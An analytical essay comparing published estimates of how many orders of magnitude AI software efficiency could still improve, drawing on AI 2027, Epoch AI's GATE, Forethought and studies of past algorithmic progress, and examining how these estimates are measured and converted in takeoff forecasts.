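*AI 2027* gives one figure that can be compared with the other estimates of headroom. In its scenario, the company's AI systems develop Agent-4 in September 2027. Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research but about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the brain, in the sense that it can learn any particular person's skills, but training it to do so takes about 4,000 times the computation that the person used.

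The calculation uses the common estimate that a human brain performs 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. Agent-4 would need 4,000 times as much, or 4 × 10^27 FLOP, to reach human performance, and 4 × 10^28 FLOP to gain ten human lifetimes' worth of knowledge. Software would therefore have 3.6 orders of magnitude (log10 of 4,000) left to gain before it learned as efficiently as a person.

This is close to the four orders of magnitude that Forethought expects between ASARA and human learning, but the two figures aren't independent, because both use Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and assume the size of a future training run. Across his plausible range, Agent-4's gap would be 1.6 to 5.6 orders of magnitude.

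The gap below the brain also depends on the size of the fictional company's computer cluster. *AI 2027* gives the company the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips when it trains Agent-4, but the takeoff supplement projects 10 million for 2027. With a tenth of the chips, the company could train Agent-4 in the same three weeks only if the software were ten times more efficient, and the gap would then be 2.6 orders of magnitude.

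In the scenario, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. If a normal year brings 0.4 orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI estimates, Agent-4 would close a gap of 3.6 orders of magnitude and match human learning in nine weeks, provided progress didn't become harder.

The scenario also allows for limits that later research overcomes. Agent-4 will soon reach the limits of its paradigm, so it designs a successor, Agent-5, which may belong to a completely new one. Someone who expects AI to find a new paradigm whenever one is exhausted has less reason to estimate the limits of any particular one.

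### Limits in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the supplement's forecast with a simulation that runs from present AI to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on it. In the simulation, AI first automates coding, then learns research taste, and finally improves itself until it levels off at "the limits of intelligence". The post introducing the model gives no value for those limits, in orders of magnitude or any other unit.

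To keep the calculation simple, the AI Futures Project ignores the limits when it analyses whether progress would accelerate. It explains that they slow progress somewhat but usually don't have much effect before superintelligence. This implies that the full simulation includes a limit, and that most runs reach superintelligence well before it becomes important.

In most runs, progress slows because new ideas are hard to find. The model compares how quickly ideas get harder to find with how quickly AI's research taste improves. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. With Lifland's median values, taste improves too slowly for this, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In the 2025 supplement, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. Doublings get shorter in only 38% of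 the new simulations, and AI would approach the limits fastest in those runs.

Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves. The AI Futures Project based that estimate on how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures. This is better evidence than the earlier guesses about years of human research, but it still has to be extrapolated beyond the human range. The model measures taste in standard deviations and places a superintelligent researcher three times as far above the median as the company's best person. At a company of 1,000 researchers, that is about 9.6 standard deviations above the median, or roughly one person in 2 × 10^21 on a bell curve. Nobody has data on whether taste at that level is possible, or whether it would still improve research at the same rate.

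The new model also allows the company's supply of chips to grow. In the supplement, a hard last step could delay superintelligence past 2100 because all progress had to come from software. Now growing compute can still bring AI to superintelligence when software progress slows, so the extreme tail of human-only years is no longer needed. As a result, the AI Futures Project reports fewer very slow takeoffs. It also reports fewer very fast ones, and gives a 38% chance that AI gets from superhuman coding to superintelligence as quickly as in the supplement's median forecast.

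Kokotajlo gives one reason why a later takeoff could be faster. By then companies would have much more computing power, and the first methods that automate research might use it very inefficiently. AI could then make large gains just by removing the waste. But the model itself tends to produce faster takeoffs when automation comes sooner.

He also finds it especially plausible that two weaknesses of current AI are real limitations: it doesn't keep learning from experience as people do, and it needs far more data than they do. He wouldn't be very surprised if recent progress had closed only a small fraction of the gap with humans on either. But he doubts that AI has to overcome these weaknesses to automate research, and he expects that automated researchers would soon find new paradigms that could overcome them.

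Three months after releasing the model, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, and Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding is now before late 2029. The revision changes when a takeoff would be expected to begin but doesn't change how much software could improve after that.

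## Can past algorithmic progress show how much is left?

One of Epoch AI's arguments for its default ceiling was that software had already gained about four orders of magnitude and would probably gain four more. Researchers have measured past progress in several ways, and some have tried to identify its sources. The speed of past progress can't show where it will stop, but its sources are more informative because some kinds of progress need growing hardware or draw on a limited supply of data.

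### How fast has software improved?

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain in efficiency each year. The researchers fitted equations relating performance to model size, amount of data and date, using results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. When they pooled the ten sets of equations that predicted best, the 95% interval for the halving time was 1.5 to 17.6 months.

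Anson Ho, the lead author, later surveyed such estimates for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Some researchers fit a statistical model, as he had done. Others pick a level of capability, find models that reached it with less and less training computation, and measure how fast the requirement fell. Most of the newer estimates are higher. In December 2025, Ho and other co-authors estimated a factor of 6 a year with their main method, and factors of 10 and 20 with two alternatives. That month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team estimated catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training computation needed to match an existing model falls. His median was a factor of 16 a year and his overall guess was 20. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) got a result close to the older figure.

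| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 0.5 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) | 0.5 |
| Ho and others, December 2025, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) | 0.8 |
| Scher, December 2025, overall guess | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) | 1.3 |
| Ho's own judgement, February 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) | 1.0 |

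The ranges are wide because companies rarely publish their training computation and few tests stay useful for long. Each trend line includes only a handful of models, so one odd pair can produce an absurd result. Ho's survey gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the computation to train. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of more than 200 million times in a year.

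The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. None of the estimates fully captures improvements in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers teach it to reason or follow instructions.

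Other work from 2026 hasn't narrowed the range. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, puts the published rates between 3 and 60 times a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to training computation, which grew nearly 5,000-fold. It attributes only a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency to advances that all developers shared, but finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. A company that far behind could gain 1.8 orders of magnitude from existing methods, but the comparison gives no estimate of how much the leader has left to gain.

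### Why a rate gives no ceiling

Suppose software improves threefold every year, or by about half an order of magnitude. Progress could continue at this pace for about six years if three orders of magnitude remain, or about 27 years if 13 remain. The rate measured today would be the same in both cases.

Progress might slow before it stops, as it does in Epoch AI's GATE, but early on the pace is nearly the same whether the ceiling is near or distant. Ho and colleagues' range of 1.5 to 64 times a year is far too wide to show the difference.

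A clear slowdown wouldn't show how much improvement is left, because ideas can become harder to find long before they run out. Tadepalli cites growth of about 140% a year in the staff of AI companies since the release of ChatGPT. If software had kept improving at a constant rate while the workforce more than doubled every year, research would already be showing diminishing returns, even if software were still far from any limit.

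Past gains show only the minimum improvement that was possible. If software has improved by four orders of magnitude since 2012, the limit in 2012 was at least four orders of magnitude away, but the gains don't show how much further away it was. This reasoning casts doubt on Cotra's lowest caps.

### The largest gain on one target

Forethought says one reason to doubt its range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is that nobody has seen a gain that large. It cites Epoch AI's finding that the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years. Epoch AI found no example of a much larger gain over any period.

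Six orders of magnitude would take three gains of this size, or nine years of work by human researchers at the pace of the GPT-2 improvement. Sixteen orders of magnitude would take eight such gains, or 24 years at the same pace. The table repeats the calculation for OpenAI's image-recognition measurements and for the total gain in language models implied by Ho and colleagues' rate.

| Measured gain | Period | OOMs | Repeats needed for 6 OOMs | Repeats needed for 16 OOMs |
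|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition to a fixed accuracy, 44-fold | 2012 to 2019 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 9.7 |
| Training a model as good as GPT-2, 100-fold | Three years | 2.0 | 3 | 8 |
| Language models, 22,000-fold (fitted trend) | 2012 to 2023 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 3.7 |

The last row makes six orders of magnitude look much more ordinary, but it is weaker evidence. The 22,000-fold gain comes from an equation, because nobody trained a language model with 2012 methods at 2023 scale, and Whitfill's correction could reduce it by about an order of magnitude.

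Long runs of improvement on one target would be rare even if software could still improve a great deal. Researchers lose interest in a target once reaching it takes little compute, and tests become too easy within a few years, which ends the record of progress. The largest recorded gain is therefore a minimum for what was possible.

But the first two orders of magnitude may be the easiest, because the first version of anything tends to be wasteful. Someone who expects eight such gains in a row must believe that researchers will keep finding new waste after removing the obvious sources. The comparison is also imperfect because the GPT-2 figure is a saving at fixed capability, whereas Forethought's allowance beyond the brain is a gain at fixed compute.

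### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They swapped components of a small transformer for older ones and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. With all the newer components they tested, the transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before 2017. Even with estimates from other papers for changes they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

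They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The avoidable part of the loss fell in proportion to training computation raised to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in training computation multiplies the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. A transformer with components from 2017 had an exponent of −0.089, so later components hardly changed the exponent.

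Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

| Source of the gain | Factor | OOMs | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Correcting the balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 0.6 | Yes |
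| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.4 | Little or not at all |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.5 | |

The correction in the second row is the Chinchilla rule. An earlier rule from OpenAI had led developers to build models too large for their data, a mistake that wasted more compute as training runs grew.

At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations give only about a 20-fold improvement, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. The other 2.2 orders of magnitude came from using the same few ideas on ever larger training runs. In a software-only takeoff, hardware is fixed, so that part of past progress would not continue. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

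Forethought makes a similar comparison for image recognition. OpenAI found that the efficiency of reaching a fixed accuracy doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI, whose estimate allows for growing scale, put the doubling time at nine months. Over seven years, those rates give 1.6 and 2.8 orders of magnitude. Forethought suspects that researchers found easy improvements each time they reached a new scale, so it lowers its estimate of the returns to research, but it makes no matching change to its ceiling.

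Gundlach and colleagues' result depends on a long extrapolation. They trained models with up to 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM runs in Ho's survey used less than 10^17 FLOP. That is about five orders of magnitude below the budgets to which Gundlach and colleagues applied the curves. When they changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists efficiency measurements at several scales among the data that researchers most need.

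Another objection is that Ho and colleagues' method can in principle separate new ideas from growing scale, because their dataset includes models trained with similar computation in different years. A reader who made this point in the discussion of Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) acknowledged that date and computation are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy. Ho also observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, so scale can't explain everything.

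If the finding is right, it weakens any argument that past progress will continue on fixed hardware, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is low. A company in a takeoff would have a fixed but very large stock of chips, so a new idea whose benefit grows with scale would help it a great deal as soon as someone found it. If Gundlach and colleagues' curves held at 10^28 FLOP, the size Forethought assumes for ASARA's training run, a transformer would be four to six orders of magnitude more efficient than an LSTM, depending on whether we hold capability or computation fixed. That extrapolation is too long to be a forecast, but it shows how a single discovery could bring most of the improvement at the low end of Forethought's range.

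Some algorithmic improvements may look unimpressive in small experiments, and a company with fixed hardware can run only a few large ones, so these improvements are harder to find when computation is scarce. Forethought accepts that returns could worsen long before software reaches its limit if further progress required massive experiments that nobody could run. The effective limit would then be below the best possible software.

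In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), Tillman calls scale-dependence only weak evidence against inferring future progress from the past, and thinks it could be used to argue for or against a software intelligence explosion. Ho thinks such an explosion is less likely than he did before he wrote his survey. He thinks innovations that bring huge gains without more computation are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. Still, he gives about a 15% chance to something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year once AI automates research, which implies that he doesn't rule out at least that much remaining improvement.

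### How much of the progress is better data?

The design of language models has changed less than the highest estimates of algorithmic progress would imply. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later. If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in that time, yet the two models use broadly similar algorithms.

He thinks much of the difference comes from data, and credits the argument to Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages. They now carefully select and rewrite text, generate more with AI, and spend billions of dollars on material for the tasks they care about. Millidge also saw signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more than in 2022 to 2024, including the success of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from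 rewards for good answers.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better data with those from better recipes for building models. They took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from 2019 data to 2025 data made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient.

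The two changes together produced a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years, whereas the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern with components of a transformer, whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold although the combined gain was 7.9-fold. In both experiments, the combined gain in orders of magnitude was about 70% of the sum of the separate gains.

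Forethought also multiplies separate estimates for its list of seven ways to learn more efficiently than the brain. If the 70% figure applied there too, the raw range of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude would shrink to about 3 to 10. The top of that range is close to the one Forethought chose by judgement, and the bottom is about one order of magnitude below the published minimum. The 70% figure comes from small changes to language models, which are a loose guide to improvements on the brain, but it is at least a measured allowance for overlap.

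Patel and Han's results may not apply to the largest models. A small network can learn only a limited amount, while a large one can absorb mediocre text and still benefit from its variety, so careful filtering may help it less. They also think newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which their experiment couldn't capture. They tested only the stage at which models learn to predict text, but they believe many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning.

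Progress through better data is limited if it comes from filtering the same web pages better. Most of the datasets Patel and Han used were selected from one archive of the web, and they call this "consumption of a finite stock". If they are right, less improvement remains than the past rate suggests. Synthetic data could extend the supply, but they didn't test how well it works.

Better data doesn't necessarily require more chips, so if it drove most past progress, the lack of new hardware would hold back a takeoff less than Gundlach and colleagues' explanation implies. Greenblatt, replying to Patel and Han, notes that much of the work on data consists of trying different datasets and seeing which model performs better, and that automated researchers could do this quickly. Ho adds that better training environments might be enough for a software intelligence explosion, though he doesn't know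 how far they could take it.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) responds to a broader objection, that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job and that collecting them could take years or decades. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Efficiency gains from better data are the largest part of Forethought's own estimate of the room for improvement beyond the brain, but the paper's argument is about how a takeoff would unfold and doesn't settle how large those gains could be in total.

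Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, makes past savings a particularly poor guide to how much improvement remains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with about 3% of its training computation. That is a gain of 1.5 orders of magnitude only if we ignore the computation used to train the larger model. Ho points out that distillation can't take a company beyond the best model it has already trained. It reduces the computation needed for existing capability, so savings from it don't show that fixed hardware could support a better system.

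### Byrnes's division of the gains

Byrnes, who expects a new brain-like paradigm, separates the kinds of progress in language models that could continue from those that can't. He says he isn't an expert on the subject and wrote the post quickly.

He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. To get this figure, he multiplies three rough guesses: a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts (networks that use only some of their parameters for each token), 1.5 for several smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for everything they left out. If only this kind of progress counted, six orders of magnitude would take more than 50 years at the past pace, compared with 13 years at threefold a year.

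A second group of optimisations is specific to one set of chips and one model, such as keeping processors busy or storing numbers in fewer bits. Companies repeat this work whenever their hardware changes. Byrnes argues that it can't produce lasting exponential improvement, because no chip can be more than 100% busy and no number can take less than one bit.

Fuller use of existing chips is the one kind of software progress whose ceiling is easy to calculate. A reader of the post collected figures for large training runs from 2019 to 2025. The runs used between 30% and 55% of their chips' theoretical capacity, with no clear upward trend. A company at 40% could gain at most a factor of 2.5, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. Calculating with fewer digits could save more, but usually only on chips designed for it, and in a software-only takeoff nobody is making new chips. These gains let a fixed data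 centre do more, but they don't reduce the number of operations a training run needs.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware were improving AI about fourfold a year. Sustained for seven years, that rate would give a factor of 16,000. Byrnes suspects that companies count some of this work twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. The company could record a 1.5-fold software gain even though utilisation has only returned to its earlier level. Some readers replied that Amodei was describing the current pace, and that progress may have been slower in the past.

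Byrnes treats better data separately. He also sets aside two kinds of change that he can't express as a factor of improvement: methods that let models handle long passages, and advances such as step-by-step reasoning that gave them new abilities.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold drop. He shows how his categories could account for the drop.

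| Source of the saving | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 0.8 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 0.7 |
| Optimisations | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Better data | 8 | 0.9 |
| Total | 600 | 2.8 |

Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years. Forethought cites the same two orders of magnitude for GPT-2, but over three years. The calculation shows that Byrnes's account is possible but doesn't test it, because he chose the factors to multiply to 600. A larger share for algorithms and a smaller one for data would fit just as well.

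The reader who collected the utilisation figures thinks Byrnes gives algorithms too little credit. Recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI use many techniques that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, and the reader estimates that Muon, a newer method of adjusting a network's weights, alone is worth a factor of 2. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that these techniques fall outside the period they studied, which ended in 2023. The same reader pointed to Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that needed about a tenth as much computation as two public model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense test. Byrnes answered that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books, so the difference could come from data.

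Other readers objected to Byrnes's categories. Reinforcement learning lets a small model solve problems that a much larger one couldn't solve before, so it could count as a gain in efficiency. It also makes new kinds of data useful, so its gains can't be neatly divided between algorithms and data. If the advances Byrnes leaves unmeasured are worth several orders of magnitude, the limit on total software improvement could be high even if his low figure for learning algorithms is right.

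Byrnes concludes that researchers get close to the best possible efficiency fairly soon after they take up an approach, and that large gains come from changing the approach. On this view, language models have little headroom left on fixed hardware, and most of Forethought's 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would have to come from a different paradigm. The history of language models gives this some support, since Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gain they can explain to one change of architecture. But Byrnes doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence, and one such change in a decade is too few to show how many more there could be.

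## Do the estimates measure the same thing?

Replacing LSTMs with transformers brought most of the past gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, but the size of that gain depends on how we measure it. We can hold capability fixed and ask how much less computation the new software needs, or hold computation fixed and ask how much more the old software would need to match the new software. The published ceilings mix these two measures. They also start from different dates and count different things, so the estimates of 4 and 16 orders of magnitude can't be compared directly.

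### Measuring down and measuring up

A saving at fixed capability is a fall in the computation needed to reach the same level of performance. When the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 100-fold, software gained two orders of magnitude by this measure. Such savings have to end, because every task needs some minimum amount of computation. Forethought points out that nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses for a single forward pass, which produces one token.

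One way to measure a software gain is to hold training compute fixed. A developer trains a better model with the same compute as before, then estimates how much compute the old software would have needed to match it. This estimate isn't limited by the minimum compute needed to reach a given level of capability, because the level being matched rises as software improves.

When extended to 10^28 FLOP, again only as an illustration, Gundlach and colleagues' curves for transformers and LSTMs show how far the two measures can differ.

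| Level to match | Transformer needs (FLOP) | LSTM needs (FLOP) | Difference (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An LSTM trained with 10^28 FLOP | 10^23.8 | 10^28 | 4.2 (saving) |
| A transformer trained with 10^28 FLOP | 10^28 | 10^33.8 | 5.8 (gain) |

The two measures differ because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, and the second row compares larger training runs. If an improvement saved the same proportion of computation at every scale, the two numbers would be equal.

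Compute-centric models assume that software progress reduces the computation needed for old capabilities by the same factor as it increases the effective size of new training runs. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE both multiply software efficiency by training computation to get effective compute. With a software efficiency of 10, old capabilities need a tenth of the computation, and any new training run is equivalent to one ten times its size. Within these models, it makes no difference which of the two effects is measured. The choice matters when someone compares a ceiling based on one kind of evidence with a ceiling based on the other.

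### When old software can never catch up

Kokotajlo and Lifland think gains measured upwards could be far larger than savings measured downwards. They raise this as an objection to Davidson's estimate of r, the returns to software research. Davidson bases his estimate mainly on savings, such as how much less computation 2025 algorithms need to match a 2015 AI, and then doubles r to allow for new capabilities, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think is too small an adjustment.

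Their example is the chess player Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. They argue that there might similarly be "effectively infinite qualitative jumps" in AI, where new training methods reach capabilities that older methods would never reach, even with infinite computation and data.

Carlsen is an imperfect stand-in for old software, because old chess programs play better on faster computers, while extra study doesn't give him a larger or faster brain. Chess is finite, so a program that tried every possible line of play would eventually play perfectly, although no computer could ever do that much computation. The upward gain over old software in chess is therefore enormous but not infinite.

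Learning algorithms come with no such guarantee. A network that can take in only 100 words at a time cannot learn to connect a clue at the start of a detective novel with the solution at the end, however long it trains. A network that reads the whole book has an infinite gain over it on this task.

As a toy example of how the numbers change near such a barrier, suppose the old software gets 21% of questions wrong with today's computation. Each tenfold increase in computation halves the part of its error rate above 5%, but no amount of computation brings the rate below 5%.

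| Error rate of the new software | Extra computation the old software needs (OOMs) |
|---|---|
| 13% | 1 |
| 9% | 2 |
| 6% | 4 |
| 5.1% | 7.3 |
| 5.01% | 10.6 |
| 5% or lower | No amount is enough |

Going from 5.1% to 5.01% adds more than three orders of magnitude, although hardly any user would notice. A drop from 5% to 1% would be far more useful, but it can't be expressed in orders of magnitude.

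An unbounded gain can't show how much better one program is than another. Programs with error rates of 4% and 1% both count as infinitely better than the old software, so the measure can't rank them. A forecaster also can't divide an infinite gain by a yearly rate of progress or enter it into a simulation that needs a finite number of doublings.

One way around this is to compare each version only with the one just before it and add up the gains. The total is finite as long as each version could match its successor with enough computation. But it no longer measures how much computation the first version would need to match the last, and it is smaller than that amount if improvements help more at larger scales.

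### Which way does Forethought measure?

Forethought says that its 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain are gains at fixed training compute, and that the room for savings in compute could be much smaller. The rest of its total, the gap between ASARA and human learning, is a saving, because it compares the compute needed to train researchers assumed to be equally good. Adding the two parts treats an order of magnitude of savings as equal to an order of magnitude of gains.

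Forethought's list of improvements beyond the brain mixes gains in capability with savings in computation. Raising IQ by more than 100 points is a gain in capability, which Forethought converts into computation. The largest entry, for the brain learning from too little data, is based on a saving of 4.7 orders of magnitude, calculated with the Chinchilla formula.

By the same formula, a learner that uses the brain's 6 × 10^23 FLOP with the best mix of size and data would have about 33 billion parameters and 3 trillion data points. The avoidable part of the loss would fall from 1.25 to 0.24. How much extra computation a brain-like learner would need to reach 0.24 depends on how it uses that computation.

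| Use of extra computation | Result | Extra computation needed (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the same number of synapses | Matches after about 12,000 years of experience | 2.6 |
| More synapses for the same 30 years of data | Never matches | Unbounded |

So one flaw in human learning amounts to 4.7 orders of magnitude measured downwards, and either 2.6 or infinitely many measured upwards. The upward figure can be smaller because a learner that is very short of data improves quickly when it gets more. Measuring upwards can give much larger numbers, as Kokotajlo and Lifland say, but it doesn't always.

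### Training, running and equivalent copies

Most published ceilings concern training, but the number of AI systems a company can use as researchers depends on how efficiently they run. Forethought estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model between two and four times as efficient to run.

Software improvements that cut training computation by six orders of magnitude would cut runtime computation by three to six orders of magnitude, and a saving of 16 orders of magnitude in training would mean 8 to 16 at runtime. The lower end of each range applies when all of the saving comes from a smaller network. Under the Chinchilla rule, a network half the size also needs half the data, so training takes a quarter of the computation and each use takes half. The upper end applies when the improvement makes every operation more productive, both in training and at runtime.

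Forethought's simulation instead measures software in equivalent parallel copies, which counts every improvement as extra copies of the AI. When training efficiency doubles, a company can train a more capable model on the same chips, and it can also run that model with about 30% less computation than a model with the same effective compute would have needed before.

To combine these effects, Forethought counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of copies, so one order of magnitude of training efficiency counts as two orders of magnitude of software in the simulation. It bases this ratio on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5.

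The choice of unit also explains why Forethought's rate of software progress looks so high. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Forethought shortens this to six months to include improvements after the main training run, then to three months because each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings in its unit. Someone who applied the three-month figure to a ceiling on training efficiency would expect software to reach the ceiling in half the time that the six-month figure implies.

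### From orders of magnitude to simulated doublings

Forethought converts its ceiling of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude twice before using it in the simulation. It first counts each order of magnitude as one year of AI progress, because effective compute for AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year, which gives 6 to 16 years. According to a footnote, it then converts the years into doublings by assuming four doublings of effective compute a year.

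Tenfold growth a year is 3.3 doublings, but the conversion rounds this up to four, which is 16-fold growth. Six orders of magnitude therefore become 24 doublings instead of about 20, and 16 orders of magnitude become 64 doublings instead of 53. The rounding raises the range from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude to between 7.2 and 19.3.

The unit being doubled is also unclear. In the formulas, each doubling is a doubling of software, which recently took three months. If the highest ceiling were 64 such doublings, it would allow 16 years of software progress at that rate. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computation, so those 16 years would equal only eight years of AI progress. No simulation could then produce ten years of AI progress, yet Forethought reports that 18% of them produce at least that much within one year.

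The published results make sense if each doubling of effective compute counts as two doublings of software, in line with Forethought's estimate for training efficiency. The table shows the range at each conversion under that assumption.

| Unit | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency (OOMs) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| AI progress at the recent pace (years) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effective compute, at four doublings a year (doublings) | 24 | 44 | 64 |
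| The same, in OOMs | 7.2 | 13.2 | 19.3 |
| Software in equivalent copies (doublings) | 48 | 88 | 128 |
| The same, in OOMs | 14.4 | 26.5 | 38.5 |
| Software progress at the recent pace (years) | 12 | 22 | 32 |

The same ceiling can thus appear as 16 orders of magnitude or as 38.5. Much of the larger number is improved capability expressed as copies, so it doesn't mean that a company could run 10^38 copies of anything. The rounding error has little effect on Forethought's main results, which are in years of progress, but it makes converting the simulation's doublings directly back into orders of magnitude of training efficiency unreliable.

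Another problem is that the conversion into years divides a distance measured upwards by a rate measured partly downwards. The tenfold yearly growth includes gains in training efficiency, which Forethought defines by the computation needed to reach a given capability. If a typical improvement is 1.4 times as large in orders of magnitude when measured upwards, as in the transformer example, then 16 orders of magnitude of room measured upwards equal about 11.5 measured downwards. The range of 6 to 16 years would shrink to roughly 4 to 11.5.

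For the same reason, larger upward gains wouldn't necessarily mean a longer burst of progress. If Kokotajlo and Lifland are right, past progress also looks larger when measured upwards. The distance to the ceiling and the yearly rate of progress would then both rise, so the number of years needed to reach the ceiling might stay about the same.

### The published figures from a common start

The table below lists the published figures, adjusted where possible to start from the beginning of 2026. The adjustment uses Epoch AI's estimate that software improves by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so it subtracts 2.4 from figures that start in 2020 and 0.4 from those that start in early 2025. "Mixed" means a saving up to the level of the brain and a gain beyond it.

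| Source | Headroom (OOMs) | Starting point | Direction | Quantity | Basis | From start of 2026 (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 2 to 5 | 2020 | Saving | Training computation for transformative AI | Judgement | 0 to 2.6 |
| Full Takeoff Model | 12 | 2020 | Saving | Training computation for AGI | Comparison with the brain | 9.6 |
| GATE, default | 4 | Early 2025 | Same either way | Efficiency of deep learning | Three rough arguments | 3.6 |
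| GATE, range | 1.7 to 8 | Early 2025 | Same either way | Efficiency of deep learning | Three rough arguments | 1.3 to 7.6 |
| *AI 2027*, Agent-4 | 3.6, to the brain only | September 2027 in the story | Saving | Training computation for one person's skills | Comparison with the brain | Unknown |
| March research note | 9 to 15 | A projected GPT-6 | Mixed | Training efficiency | The brain and seven possible gains | Unknown |
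| *Three Types* | About 12 or 13 | A projected GPT-6 | Mixed | Training efficiency | The brain and possible gains beyond it | Unknown |
| August study | 6 to 16 | ASARA | Mixed | Training efficiency | The brain and seven possible gains | About 9 to 19 |
| August study, gradual variant | 9 to 19 | AI of 2025 | Mixed | Training efficiency | As above, plus progress before ASARA | About 9 to 19 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's main forecast isn't in the table because it measures distance in years of human research, and nobody has published a rule for converting those years into computation. The "unknown" entries start from AI systems that didn't exist when the estimates were written, and the sources don't give the software progress expected before those systems arrive.

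Measuring the estimates from the same starting point brings GATE's default closer to the Full Takeoff Model's estimate but moves it further from Forethought's range. The gap between GATE's default and the middle of that range grows from seven orders of magnitude to about ten, because Forethought starts from much better software.

The comparison also depends on the assumed pace of software progress. Ho judges that software efficiency now grows tenfold a year. At that pace, GATE's default would have fallen to three orders of magnitude by the start of 2026. If software had improved that quickly since 2020, the Full Takeoff Model would have six orders of magnitude left, and software would already have passed all of Cotra's caps. But Ho's figure describes recent progress, so applying it to the whole period probably overstates the change.

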